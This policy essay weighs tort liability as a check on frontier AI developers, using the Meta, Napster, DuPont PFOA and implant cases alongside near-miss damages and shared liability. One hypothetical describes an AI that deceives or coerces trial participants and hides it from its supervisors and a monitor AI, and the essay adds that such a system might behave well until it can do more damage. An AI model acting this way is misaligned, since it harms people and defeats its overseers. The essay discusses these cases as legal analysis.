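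On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child who became addicted to their platforms. Meta had lost a case in New Mexico the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury awarded the plaintiff, now a young woman, $6 million, and the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the company is challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

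The plaintiff blamed the design of the apps rather than the posts on them, partly to get around Section 230. Families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT also blame its design.

In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta also promised stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement cut short a federal trial in California where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

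New Mexico then won a much larger verdict over privacy. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* quotes the state's attorney general calling it one of the largest verdicts a single state has won against a company. The trial judge or an appeals court could still reduce it.

| Meta's payment or award against it | Amount | Share of previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
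| FTC privacy penalty, 2019 | $5 billion | 9.0% |
| Texas facial recognition settlement, 2024 | $1.4 billion | 1.0% |
| Los Angeles verdict, 2026 (shared with Google) | $6 million | Under 0.01% |
| New Mexico order on young users, 2026 | $567 million | 0.3% |
| Settlement with 47 states, 2026 | $17 billion | 8.5% |
| New Mexico privacy verdict, 2026 | $25 billion | 12.4% |

Meta's $17 billion settlement was more than three times its 2019 penalty, but about the same share of its revenue, which had also grown. The settlement came to roughly $50 per American, while the New Mexico order on young users came to about $270 per resident in a state of 2.1 million people. If every state had won at that rate, Meta would have owed about $90 billion, so it had good reason to settle before more juries heard the evidence.

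Meta began changing its products before it lost any of these cases. In September 2024, eleven months after dozens of states sued, Instagram started putting teenagers into accounts with stricter default settings. Lawmakers in several countries were also threatening to restrict teenagers' access, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on Meta. By then, Instagram had been popular with teenagers for more than ten years. The lawsuits seem to have changed how Meta treats young users, but they came much too late to affect when it released its products.

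### Why copyright claims shut down Napster

Napster, released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Record companies sued that December. In *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001), a federal appeals court held that the company was probably liable for its users' copying and largely upheld an injunction ordering it to stop. Napster tried to filter out copyrighted songs, but the trial judge would not let it run the service until the filter caught all of them. Napster went offline in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

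The injunction against Napster mattered more than the damages. A company that only has to pay damages can carry on if its business earns more than it pays out, as Facebook did after 2019. The injunction took that option away from Napster, whose whole business was copying songs. Meta, by contrast, could drop face recognition and still sell advertising.

Damages alone might have bankrupted Napster. At the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful copying, 100 songs could have cost it $15 million, as much as it raised from venture investors in May 2000. When it went bankrupt, it listed assets of about $8 million and debts of $101 million. Facebook made $22 billion in profit in 2018, so it could pay its $5 billion penalty with less than three months' earnings. Anthropic faced the same maximum per work for its pirated books, but it had billions from investors and a ruling that training on the books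 was lawful.

The record companies also went after Napster's backers. Music companies sued Bertelsmann, a German media group that had lent Napster about $85 million, for keeping the service running. By 2007 Bertelsmann had agreed to pay them at least $300 million, more than three times its loan. A few cases like this could make investors much more careful about which companies they fund. The lawsuits did not stop file sharing, though, because Napster's users moved to Kazaa and other programs that were harder to shut down.

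### Did DuPont's pollution pay?

Like the self-driving crashes, these court cases leave out any harm that the threat of liability prevented, and they also leave out harm that never reached a court. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) examined a company's original decision more directly by reading thousands of internal documents from DuPont, which used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon.

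In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the company's West Virginia plant and found PFOA in it. The company already knew that the chemical was toxic and built up in the human body. Executives met to consider giving up PFOA or incinerating the waste, but they did neither and doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate that giving up PFOA would have cost DuPont about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars, while the incinerator would have cost only $19 million. They put the harm to health at at least $369 million, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people who lived nearby. If the incinerator had prevented most of that harm, its value to society would have been nearly 20 times its price.

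DuPont's payments also far exceeded the price of an incinerator, but they came decades later. The right-hand column below shows each payment discounted at 9.8% a year, the risk-free interest rate in 1984.

| DuPont's payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with local residents, 2005, including a health study and medical monitoring | About $457 million | $64 million |
| Penalty for withholding information from regulators, 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
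| Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits, 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million, so an executive who cared only about shareholders would have bought the $19 million incinerator only if DuPont had more than a 19% chance of having to pay. Liability failed to encourage this precaution because payment was so uncertain and so late, even though cheap safeguards should be the easiest for it to encourage.

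Nobody knows what chance of liability DuPont's executives assumed. Shapira and Zingales argue that it was below 19%, because residents won only through four lucky events. They found a lawyer who had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay neighbours $400 each to join a health study, which about 65,000 did. If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

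This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any history seems improbable once you break it into enough steps. Another lawyer might have found another route. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered companies reduced penalties for reporting chemical risks they had not previously disclosed. Companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

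The 19% figure also depends on the high interest rates of 1984. At 5% a year, DuPont's payments would have been worth about $300 million, and an incinerator running until 2013 would have paid for itself if the chance of being caught was at least about 9%. Including later payments changes the figure less. In 2023 DuPont and two related companies agreed to pay water suppliers $1.185 billion over PFOA and similar chemicals. At the 1984 rates, counting the whole sum adds only $31 million in 1984 money and lowers the threshold from 19% to about 15%.

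DuPont's managers also had a reason not to learn more. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, but executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". By the time the press noticed, the people who had made the 1984 decision had died, retired or gone unmentioned. Some AI harms come to light much faster. The Raines sued OpenAI four months after their son's death. But if a model slowly made millions of people worse at their jobs, the harm might take as long to come to light as DuPont's did.

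### What happened when parent companies gained protection?

A legal change that affects only some companies gives stronger evidence than a single case. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies one such change. Under the Superfund law of 1980, American polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts made its parent company pay if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. Others did so only if the parent had run the plant itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court adopted the narrower rule nationwide.

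Parent companies in the first group of regions therefore gained protection that those in the second group already had. Akey and Appel compared how pollution changed in the two groups, so any national trend that affected both would cancel out. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than other plants. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were producing about as much as before but taking less care to limit pollution. The increase came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial condition, which were the most likely to leave others to pay for their pollution. Shares in the parents with the most to gain rose by about 1% around the time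 the Supreme Court heard the case. In contrast, oil producers in Texas polluted less when the state made them post bonds.

This is good evidence that companies respond to liability, since they took less care when they expected to pay less. But the response was modest, and cleaning up a toxic site is a familiar expense. It costs $43 million on average, and a parent company with several plants can reasonably estimate how often it will have to pay. Frontier developers have no such experience with catastrophes. We also can't scale up a 5–9% response to predict how a company would respond to the risk of a loss that could bankrupt it, because once the company is bankrupt, a larger loss costs its owners nothing more.

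### Does liability discourage research?

Companies often argue that liability stops them from developing useful products. Economists call this over-deterrence when the products would have done more good than harm. Over-deterrence is a real danger, but on average liability seems to increase research.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. At very high levels of liability, the effect turned negative.

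A company threatened with lawsuits can design a safer product or give up on it, and companies seem to have chosen the safer design more often until liability became severe. However, the study compares different companies rather than following a change in the law, and companies that invent a lot may simply have riskier products and need more insurance.

In work the Cato Institute summarises, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied states that capped damages for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, inventors filed about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments where a cap was in force. The caps made doctors less afraid of malpractice suits, and so less eager to buy safer instruments to avoid being sued. The effect was strongest in fields such as surgery, where patients sue often, and negligible in dentistry. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not fall. Patent counts don't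 show whether patients were better off, though, because doctors may have been buying some of those instruments only to protect themselves in court.

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines how companies respond to being sued, as opposed to fearing a lawsuit. It follows 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered once it ended. The company's patenting and its work on other types of device didn't slow down.

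Part of the delay may have come from the lawsuits themselves, since redesigning a device can look like an admission that the old one was defective. If so, litigation sometimes keeps the more dangerous version on the market longer. But Galasso and Luo also found that devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. An AI developer can update a model within days, so it would have less excuse to wait seven years, but its lawyers might still advise against a fix that could look like an admission.

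### Useful products that liability stopped

Legal costs may lead a company to stop selling a product even if it wins in court. Econlib gives the example of the Copper-7, a contraceptive device made by G. D. Searle. The company spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending itself against four lawsuits. Annual sales were only $11 million, so Searle stopped selling the device. The Copper-7 may not have been harmless, however, as a jury later awarded $8.75 million to a woman who said it had made her infertile.

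A Cato Institute article argues that product liability falls hardest on new products with uncertain risks, and so can block inventions that would prevent accidents. In an experiment by Viscusi, judges preferred an old product with well-known hazards to a new one with uncertain risks, even when the new one was safer on average. An AI system that made fewer mistakes than doctors could face the same problem if its mistakes were unfamiliar.

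The best-documented case of over-deterrence involves jaw implants. Vitek, the leading American maker, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants started to break up inside patients. Patients sued DuPont, which had plenty of money and had supplied the five cents' worth of plastic in each implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $25,000 for each claimant.

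DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers had trouble getting materials even though nobody had complained about their products.

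Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier sells to implant makers, whose demand at a price p is 1 − p, so nobody will pay more than 1. It costs the supplier nothing to make the material, but it expects to lose an amount l to lawsuits on every unit sold. Its profit is

(p − l)(1 − p)

which is largest when p = (1 + l)/2. With no liability, the price is 0.5. If l is 0.4, the price rises to 0.7 and the supplier sells less. Once l reaches 1, no price that a customer would pay can cover the lawsuits, so the supplier leaves the market. It loses little by leaving, because it sells nearly all of its material to other industries. The cost falls on the implant makers and their patients.

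Galasso and Luo measured this effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because failures of those implants could have put inventors off for other reasons. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. They also fell relative to implant patents by foreign companies, which could still buy materials abroad, so a general loss of interest in implants is an unlikely explanation. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the harm from any injuries they might have caused.

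They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply general-purpose technology to many start-ups. If a start-up used a developer's model to advise patients and went bankrupt after bad advice injured them, the patients would have good reason to sue the developer instead. The developer might respond by refusing to sell to medical start-ups, which would cost it very little, and still release its next model on schedule. Liability would have blocked a possibly valuable use without making the developer any more careful about its main product.

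Congress dealt with the implant shortage in 1998 by protecting suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting began to recover four or five years later. A similar exemption for AI developers would be harder to justify. DuPont had no special knowledge of jaw surgery and sold Vitek an ordinary plastic, whereas an AI developer trains the model that gives the advice and can often correct a dangerous fault more easily than the start-ups that use the model.

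## What if the harm is greater than the company can pay?

Patients of Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, sued DuPont because Vitek had no money left to pay them. A frontier AI developer is far richer than Vitek was, but an AI catastrophe could still cost more than any company owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages a court could award.

Steven Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If H is the harm and A is the most that claimants could collect, including any insurance, the company pays whichever is smaller. Under strict liability, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

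x + p(x) × min(H, A)

The best level of care for society still minimises x + p(x)H. When H is greater than A, the company spends too little on care. It also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller, unless doing so would bring the harm below A.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $5 trillion of damage with the more profitable release and $1 trillion with the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release.

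He also describes a developer with $5 billion of assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below add each programme's cost to the expected harm (for society) or the expected liability (for the developer).

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
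| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is much the best for society, but the developer buys the basic one.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would work better here, because a developer that takes enough care owes nothing even if a disaster happens. This is partly true. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would buy it, since $50 million is less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But a court that followed Hand's test would require the comprehensive programme, and the developer would rather risk bankruptcy than spend $200 million on it. It would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $30 billion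 of assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

### How much could claimants collect?

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a hypothetical example from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy. Someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic is worth $800 billion, so even if the victims could sell the whole company at that price, they would recover only 16% of their losses. Ball concludes that a company has little incentive to prevent such a catastrophe if doing so costs it money now.

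Baker thinks this understates the incentive. He assumes that the company would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion, because much of its market value is goodwill. If the attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening, the expected harm is $500 million and the company's expected liability is $40 million. In his model, each extra dollar of safety spending removes the same share of the remaining risk, and about $20 million cuts it tenfold. The company spends $13.3 million, when $35.2 million would be best for society. It bears only 8% of the expected harm but spends 38% of the ideal amount, because the first dollars reduce the risk most. That still leaves about $109 million of expected harm, compared with $8.7 million if it spent the ideal amount.

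Cash is the easiest asset to collect. Using the October 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that, excluding banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger reserves at the end of June. The November share sale added to this, but possibly by less than the full $81 billion, because existing shareholders planned to sell some of their own shares at the same time.

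The $131 billion would just cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina, an estimated $125 billion according to Friedman (2025) in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. It would cover 2.6% of the damage from the cyberattack in Ball's example, and less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Friedman cites as COVID-19's cost to the United States.

Anthropic may also have spent the cash by the time a court gives judgment, because it has committed to buying so much computing power. If the company went bankrupt, its suppliers would claim alongside the victims. Lenders with security over particular assets are paid first, and ordinary creditors then share what remains in proportion to their claims. If victims claimed $500 billion and suppliers $300 billion, the victims would get about $82 billion of the $131 billion, or 16% of their losses.

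Market value is even harder to collect, because most of it reflects profit that investors expect in later years. That profit depends on customers, staff and permission to operate, and the company could lose all three after a catastrophe. Few buyers would pay much for a model that had helped cause a disaster, and governments might not let anyone run it. Victims could accept shares in a reorganised company, as asbestos victims did after Johns-Manville went bankrupt, but those shares would have value only if the company kept selling AI.

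A developer with a rich parent, such as Google DeepMind, looks better able to pay. However, a parent can often avoid its subsidiary's debts, and American parent companies let their plants pollute more after the Supreme Court gave them this protection. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or bad for society, so a company might not have to pay as much as it could.

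As Weil told Filan, nobody could sue after human extinction, or after a disaster that stopped the legal system from working. A company's expected liability for these outcomes is therefore zero, however wealthy it is. In a smaller catastrophe, the courts would still work, but the damages would bankrupt the company. If an AI system killed a million people and a court awarded $5 million for each, the damages would be $5 trillion.

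### Punitive damages for near misses

A court might still make a company pay for risking a catastrophe, even if the company could not pay for the catastrophe itself. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are incidents that cause harm the company can afford to compensate but that could plausibly have been catastrophes.

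In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from the weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer a loss of $100,000. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

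That award would be large enough only if a near miss was certain to happen. Otherwise the court would have to scale it up, as with Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier. If P is the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and N the chance of a near miss, each near miss should carry damages of

P × H / N

A system with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm has an expected harm of $100 million. If the chance of a near miss is 1 in 50, the award for each one should be $5 billion, so that the company expects to pay $100 million. In the clinical trial, if such a failure had only a 1-in-10 chance, the award should be $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

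The company must also be able to pay the award, or the judgment-proof problem returns. A near miss must therefore be at least H/A times as likely as a catastrophe. If claimants could collect $400 billion, a near miss must be at least 25 times as likely as a $10 trillion catastrophe. In the example above, it is 2,000 times as likely, so the company can easily pay the $5 billion award.

Extinction is much harder to cover. At $5 million for each of 8 billion people, the harm is $40 quadrillion. If the developer paid $400 billion for each near miss, near misses would have to be 100,000 times as likely as extinction for damages to cover that harm. Damages could cover a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the system had at least a 1-in-10 chance of a near miss. To cover a one-in-a-thousand chance, the developer would need to suffer 100 near misses on average and pay for each, which is impossible.

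### Would near-miss damages work?

A jury would have to estimate P, and experts disagree widely about it. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Those figures concern AI in general, and estimating the risk from one system is no easier. If the plaintiffs' expert says 1 in 10,000 and the company's says 1 in a million, the right award in the $10 trillion example could be anywhere from $500 million to $50 billion. The errors would not cancel out, because if juries chose each extreme half the time, the average award would be about $25 billion, five times the $5 billion implied by a middle estimate of 1 in 100,000.

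Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, stated or not. He adds that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make the estimate because it decides later, after seeing how the system failed. But many policies need only a rough estimate. A $2 million test that halves the risk is worth buying whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. A regulator can therefore order the test without deciding which estimate is right, while a jury awarding near-miss damages has to choose a figure for the risk.

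In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes surveying experts, including AI developers, to estimate risks, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Trout intended the surveys to set fees for government insurance, but a court could use them too.

The law on punitive damages is a more immediate obstacle. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove after an AI accident. But they could not remove the constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely be much more than nine times the compensation. The award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. Limiting it to nine times would reduce it from $2 billion to $90 million.

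Weil notes that some precedents support higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and almost everyone killed in a catastrophe would be outside it. A legislature might do better to set a fine paid to the government, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

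Some catastrophes may come without warning. Weil accepts that his remedy fails if developers and their insurers can be confident that near misses won't happen, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. Criminals who misuse AI will probably give some warning, since failed attacks should be more common than successful ones. A system that deceives its supervisors is more worrying. The one in Weil's example was caught because it cheated for the sake of a single trial, but a system with longer-term goals might behave well until it could do much more damage. The remedy also doesn't apply to an incident that injures nobody, like Waymo's in the construction zones, because nobody has grounds to sue.

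Finally, companies might learn to avoid only the small incidents. Damages for near misses reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the same precautions prevent both. In the $10 trillion example, the company expects to pay $5 billion for a near miss and at most $400 billion for a catastrophe. Here is what it would do if offered three precautions at $30 million each:

| Effect of the precaution | Saving to the company | Expected catastrophic harm prevented | Does the company buy it? |
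|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $52 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Halves only the chance of a near miss | $50 million | None | Yes |
| Halves only the chance of a catastrophe | $2 million | $50 million | No |

A filter that stops amateurs from getting help with crude poisons might mainly prevent near misses, while protecting a model from theft by a foreign government might mainly prevent catastrophes.

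In principle, a well-informed court could correct this. If a company halved only the chance of a near miss, the formula would double the award to $10 billion, and the company would save nothing. If it instead halved the chance of a catastrophe, the award would fall to $2.5 billion. But a jury sees only the incident that happened, and would struggle to tell a safe developer from one that had only learned to avoid embarrassing failures. Weil admits that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary harm may do less to prevent the uninsurable kind. Nobody has measured how much the two sets of precautions overlap.

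### Can liability make developers less careful?

Ramakrishnan calls liability after the fact "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". His main concern is that it discourages developers from investigating their own models. A developer that tests thoroughly can cite the tests as evidence of reasonable care. But the results may also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the developer knew of the danger, which can justify punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable pressure on AI developers, even though society relies on them to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

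A developer is most tempted not to look for flaws when fixing them would be expensive. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would do $2 billion of expected harm, and fixing it would mean a delay costing $1 billion. The developer expects to pay $600 million if it releases a flawed model unknowingly, and $1.8 billion if its records show that it knew.

If the developer doesn't test, its expected cost is 10% of $600 million, or $60 million. If it tests, it will delay if it finds the flaw, because the delay costs less than the damages. Its expected cost is then 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million. Not testing therefore saves the developer an expected $40 million plus the price of the test. For society, the test is worth $100 million, because it has a 10% chance of preventing $2 billion of harm at a cost of $1 billion.

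Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover harm. If the developer in this example had to pay $1.8 billion whether or not it knew of the flaw, skipping the test would cost it $180 million on average, so it would run the test. He suggests similar damages for developers that don't hire independent evaluators or that skip a precaution a comparable rival uses. After a catastrophe, directors who had failed to hire evaluators would be personally liable. They couldn't pay trillions of dollars either, but they may care more about losing their own savings than about the company's bankruptcy.

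The way a developer releases its model also affects what victims can prove. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can keep logs that show who used the model in a cyberattack. If it publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Liability therefore gives the developer a reason to publish the parameters, even though that is the riskier choice. Under negligence, a court could at least hold that choice against the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability lacks this check, because courts applying it do not consider whether the developer's choice was reasonable.

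A company that has already caused a disaster may become more reckless while it waits for the verdict. If a developer is worth $400 billion and expects to owe $600 billion, its shareholders will get nothing unless it gains more than $200 billion before it has to pay. The developer could rush out a model with a 10% chance of adding $500 billion to its value and a 10% chance of doing another $1 trillion of harm. Society would lose $50 billion on average, but the shareholders would have a 10% chance of keeping $300 billion and nothing more to lose. Economists call this gambling for resurrection, and Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in financial trouble would try it by racing towards superhuman AI.

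All of this assumes that developers judge their risks correctly. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to deploy are those that most underestimate the danger. The threat of damages cannot deter a developer that is sure its model is safe, but a compulsory test could stop the deployment.

### Should rivals pay what one developer cannot?

When an American insurer fails, a state guaranty association pays its policyholders and collects the money from the surviving insurers. Friedman proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the others would cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

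This would raise more money, though not enough for the worst cases. If claimants could collect $400 billion from each of five developers, they would have $2 trillion, or 40% of the damage in Ball's example, compared with 8% from one company. Guaranty associations work because the surviving insurers can usually still pay, but an AI catastrophe would probably frighten customers and investors away from the whole industry. If the other four developers lost half their value, the total would drop to $1.2 trillion.

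Friedman also wants to give rivals a financial reason to watch each other. If a catastrophe at one developer would cost each of the other four $400 billion, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save each of them $400 million on average. A $10 million inspection would then be worthwhile even if one developer paid for it alone, though each would prefer someone else to pay. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits. They would also have more reason to share alignment tools, which are hard to profit from because others can copy them. He suggests they might set up mutual insurance funds like those of large American law firms, with better cover for safer members.

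The formula for dividing damages ignores how careful a developer is, because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how big the developer is. A developer that doubled its safety testing would still owe the same share of a rival's damages. Counting audit results would lower that share, but somebody would have to decide which audits to trust.

Sharing the cost could encourage carelessness if developers expected rivals to pay for their mistakes. Friedman's simplest answer is for rivals to pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. That company would then have as much to lose as it does now, so it would become more careful only if its rivals found a way to pressure it. He would consider an exception for a developer close to a safety breakthrough, though that developer might have to repay its rivals over time. Such an exception would be dangerous because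 any leading developer could take more risks in the hope of qualifying.

Closer cooperation also makes collusion easier. If two developers agree to postpone their releases for three months of safety work, they also spare each other three months of competition, so they might agree to a delay for profit rather than safety. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under American competition law, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Large developers could abuse an exemption to impose expensive standards on start-ups, so a public authority would need to review the agreements.

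The scheme could hurt small companies even without collusion. In Ball's example, if the responsible developer paid $400 billion, a 1% share of the remaining $4.6 trillion would be $46 billion. Few start-ups could survive that bill for another company's mistake, and some might move abroad to avoid it. Friedman acknowledges that rivals would also have little reason to monitor each other if courts rarely held any developer liable.

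### Should tort law lead or fill gaps?

In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play a subsidiary role in governing frontier AI. It could fill the gap until legislators set safety standards and support those standards afterwards. If they had to choose between tort law and regulation, they would probably choose regulation, mainly because damages cannot deter a company from causing harm greater than its own value. Weil replied three months later that liability should play the central role. He thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks they don't pay for, and that liability is the most direct way to make them pay.

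When a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, economists often prefer a tax. Weil thinks a tax suits climate change better than AI, because a government can measure a ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular polluter. With AI, he expects that measuring the risk a model adds will be hard in advance, but that tracing an injury to a model afterwards will often be possible.

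The two sides disagree most about who knows enough to choose the precautions. Weil argues that regulators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules work best for established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, so he wants developers to have a financial reason to seek new methods. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that liability is more adaptable than regulation and harder for an industry to capture. But they object that liability leaves each developer to rely on its own view of the danger, while a regulator can require precautions even from a developer that sees no need for them.

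They also object that tort law develops slowly, because it depends on cases reaching court and most cases settle. Weil responds by proposing legislation that sets out strict liability and near-miss damages in advance. He argues that the expectation of paying changes a company's behaviour, and that a statute can create this expectation before anyone has won a case.

Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature and that America should build on tort law instead, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do.

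Weil argues that negligence doesn't cover failures that science can't yet predict or prevent, but Ramakrishnan still thinks a court can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a developer that admitted it couldn't control its model's dangerous behaviour would risk punitive damages.

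Weil's case for liability is strong when a company can pay for the harm, because damages can reflect the actual loss and developers can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. For larger harms, his approach depends on near-miss damages, which American courts would probably reduce to a small fraction of what the formula requires. No court can act after extinction, so something has to restrain the developer beforehand. Weil himself would let legislatures require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy the insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not deploy the model. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation, though in practice insurers and investors would license deployment in place of officials.

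Both sides also accept that tort law can do little about some political harms, such as disinformation and election interference. These may affect millions of voters without physically injuring any of them or causing them a loss of property.

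## What if the harm is spread over many people or cannot be traced?

Some harms affect so many people, or have so many causes, that few victims can sue successfully. A developer may be able to pay for all of this harm and still expect to pay almost nothing, because q, the chance that it will have to pay, is close to zero.

### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose a developer's AI shopping assistant steers people towards worse deals, and 10 million of them lose $20 each, for a total of $200 million. In California the fee for filing a small claim starts at $30, so a victim who sued alone would risk more than she had lost. Most victims would never notice the loss. If one in 10,000 sued and won, the company would pay $20,000.

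A class action lets one victim sue on behalf of all the victims. A lawyer who might receive a quarter of $200 million can afford to hire experts and spend years on the case, but no lawyer would do that for a share of $20. The amount the company pays depends on the kind of settlement. Some settlements create a fixed fund, while others pay only the people who send in a claim. In a 2019 study of consumer class actions, the FTC found a median claims rate of 9%.

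| How the victims sue | What the company pays, before legal fees |
|---|---|
| One in 10,000 sues alone | $20,000 |
| Class action that pays only those who claim (9%) | $18 million |
| Class action with a fixed fund | $200 million |

A $30 million safeguard that would have prevented the loss would save the company money only if the company expected to pay into a fixed fund. As long as the company pays, deterrence doesn't depend on whether the victims collect their $20.

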